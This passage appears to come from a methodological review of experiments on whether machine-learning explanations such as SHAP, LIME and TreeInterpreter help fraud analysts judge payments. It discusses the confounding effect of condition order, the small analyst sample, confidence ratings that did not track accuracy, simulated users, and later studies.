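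The new cost measure can't explain the divergence. In the second experiment, explanations gave no clear advantage over the score alone in plain accuracy either. And if the analysts had kept their 2021 rates of catching fraud and blocking customers, with 15% fraud and payments of equal size, they would have lost about 13.8% of revenue with the score alone and between 11.5% and 12.4% with explanations, so the explanations would still have looked useful. The analysts must therefore have made different decisions in the second experiment.

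Other conclusions do depend on the measure. In the second experiment, LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest loss. The score raised accuracy by about 6 points over the data alone (*p* = .03) but barely changed the revenue lost, because analysts caught no more fraud with it. They only wrongly blocked fewer customers, a mistake that costs less than missing fraud.

It is harder to say why the analysts decided differently. They may have relied on work habits that didn't suit the artificial mix of payments. With data only, they declined 25% of payments when about half were fraudulent and 22% when about 15% were, so they barely adjusted to the extra fraud. But this doesn't explain why they did so badly with the score in particular the first time. The option to escalate could have contributed. In the second experiment's score condition, they escalated only 11 payments, and if all 11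 were frauds that counted as caught, this would explain about 7 of the 16 points. Experience from the first experiment might explain why every condition improved, but not why one improved much more than the rest.

The fraud rate, the escalation option, the questions after each payment and the analysts' experience all changed at once, so the two experiments can't separate their effects. A third experiment could do so by crossing two fraud rates with the presence or absence of the escalation option, and testing the score alone and at least one explanation method in each of the four versions.

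### Three analysts, one order

The intervals above account for which payments were sampled, but not which analysts. If all three analysts did better with SHAP than with LIME, that would be weak evidence about other analysts, because three people equally likely to do better with either method would all do better with the same one a quarter of the time. If the advantage of one method varies between analysts with a standard deviation of 5 points, testing only three analysts contributes a standard error of 2.9 points, however many payments they review.

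Amarasinghe and colleagues fitted regressions that adjust for each analyst's usual speed and still found slowdowns of 15.9 seconds for SHAP and 14.2 seconds for TreeInterpreter. The adjustment accounts for differences in speed among the three analysts, but it can't show how a fourth would respond. They also point out that these three were all the analysts available for this system, which is a good answer if the retailer is deciding only for its current team.

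The order of conditions is a more serious problem. Both experiments began with data only, then added the score, then the explanations, so any effect of practice or boredom is mixed with the effect of the extra information. In the second experiment, SHAP came first among the explanations, and the random and irrelevant ones came last. The researchers suggest that by then the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations, which would make the random and irrelevant ones look better than they are. The analysts also approved more payments as the experiment went on, from 81% with the score alone to about 86% in the last two conditions. That increase might explain why they caught fewer frauds with every kind of explanation than with the score alone.

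All the explanations had the same format, so the researchers could have randomly assigned each payment to an explanation method or to no explanation. This would have spread the effects of practice and boredom evenly across those conditions.

### What the ratings picked up

In the second experiment, the analysts rated how confident they were and whether they had enough information, each on a scale from 1 to 5, after every payment in every condition. They rated the information 4 or 5 for 43% of payments with data only and 54% with the score, and the three explanation methods together raised this by about 10 more points (*p* < .06). They chose "I'm sure" 12% of the time with data only and 24% with the score. The explanation methods added more than 10 points here too, but the added confidence brought the retailer no measurable benefit.

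Someone choosing by these ratings would have adopted explanations that slowed the work without improving it. The first experiment could not have revealed this mismatch because participants rated only the explanations, so there were no ratings of the score alone for comparison. Some of the rise may also be due to order, since people tend to grow more confident as a task becomes familiar.

When the analysts were then shown the random and irrelevant explanations, their ratings of the information fell below those for the data alone, although they still had all the data and the score. Familiarity can't explain this drop. When asked about the information, they evidently rated only the six listed features. They could tell that those features were useless, which could not be determined from the revenue figures. Ratings of this kind can therefore weed out an explanation that experts find senseless,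 and the 2021 ratings of speed correctly identified the slowest method. But higher ratings did not identify a method that led to better decisions in either experiment.

### Simulated analysts

The two experiments relied on the same three busy professionals, so they could test only three real methods. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) had proposed screening methods beforehand with *simulated users*, which are machine learning models that receive the same information as a participant and learn to give the right answer. If a simulated user does no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation probably contains little that would help with the task.

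Martin and colleagues simulated the second experiment. For each explanation method, they trained a model to act as a simulated user, using the data, score and explanation for 1,000 payments, and tested it on the 500 payments that the analysts had seen. The simulated users lost 7.1% of revenue with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with SHAP, 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% without explanations. The intervals overlapped, so no method was clearly better than another or than no explanation. Martin and colleagues conclude that the simulation corroborates the experiment with people.

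This is weak corroboration, because two imprecise experiments will often both fail to find a difference, whether or not one exists. The averages also differ, since the simulated users did better with SHAP and TreeInterpreter than without explanations, while the analysts did slightly worse. Both groups had their worst result with LIME, but so did the fraud model on its own, which suggests that the payments used in the LIME condition were the reason. A null result was likely for the simulated users anyway, because they already had the full payment record and the model's score.

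The simulated users did not closely imitate the analysts' individual decisions either. Their output ranked a payment that an analyst had judged fraudulent above one that the analyst had not between 68% and 73% of the time. The fraud model's own score did about as well (70% to 73%). Martin and colleagues don't regard simulation as a replacement for testing people, because real analysts have outside knowledge and lack the time to study every detail.

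Simulation was more informative when the researchers removed the payment data and left only the score and the six listed features. Losses hardly changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2%) and rose somewhat with SHAP (9.7%) and more with LIME (15.2%), whose explanations kept listing the same features. This suggests that explanations could instead serve as a short summary that saves analysts from reading all 112 fields. Nobody has shown that analysts would decide as well from the summary, and the analysts said that almost any feature can matter when a payment is legitimate.

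### Later work on fraud analysts

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, co-written by Jesus, fixes several of these weaknesses. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, including real card payments. Each person saw some cases without an explanation and others with explanations from several of eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in hidden features. The researchers randomised the conditions and kept the display identical.

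No version significantly changed accuracy. The largest estimated improvement came from a version that fills in each hidden feature independently, with an odds ratio of 1.19 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 80% of the time without explanations, they would be right between about 76% and 87% of the time with them, so even this larger study cannot rule out a useful gain or a harmful loss. Three versions significantly raised confidence, with odds ratios of about 1.5, and people found some versions much clearer than others. The most common result of the earlier experiment, more confidence without better decisions, reappeared when the order was random.

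The study also supports the concern that order affects results. Participants' typical decision times fell significantly as they reviewed more cases, whatever explanation they saw. If the methods had been tested in a fixed order, this practice effect would have made the later ones look faster than they were.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system in use for finding money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move stolen funds. Its analysts found SHAP charts slow to interpret and reported that summaries written by a language model helped them decide sooner whether an alert deserved investigation. The paper gives no timings from a controlled comparison to confirm this, and analysts in the retailer's second experiment were more positive about explanations that made them slower.
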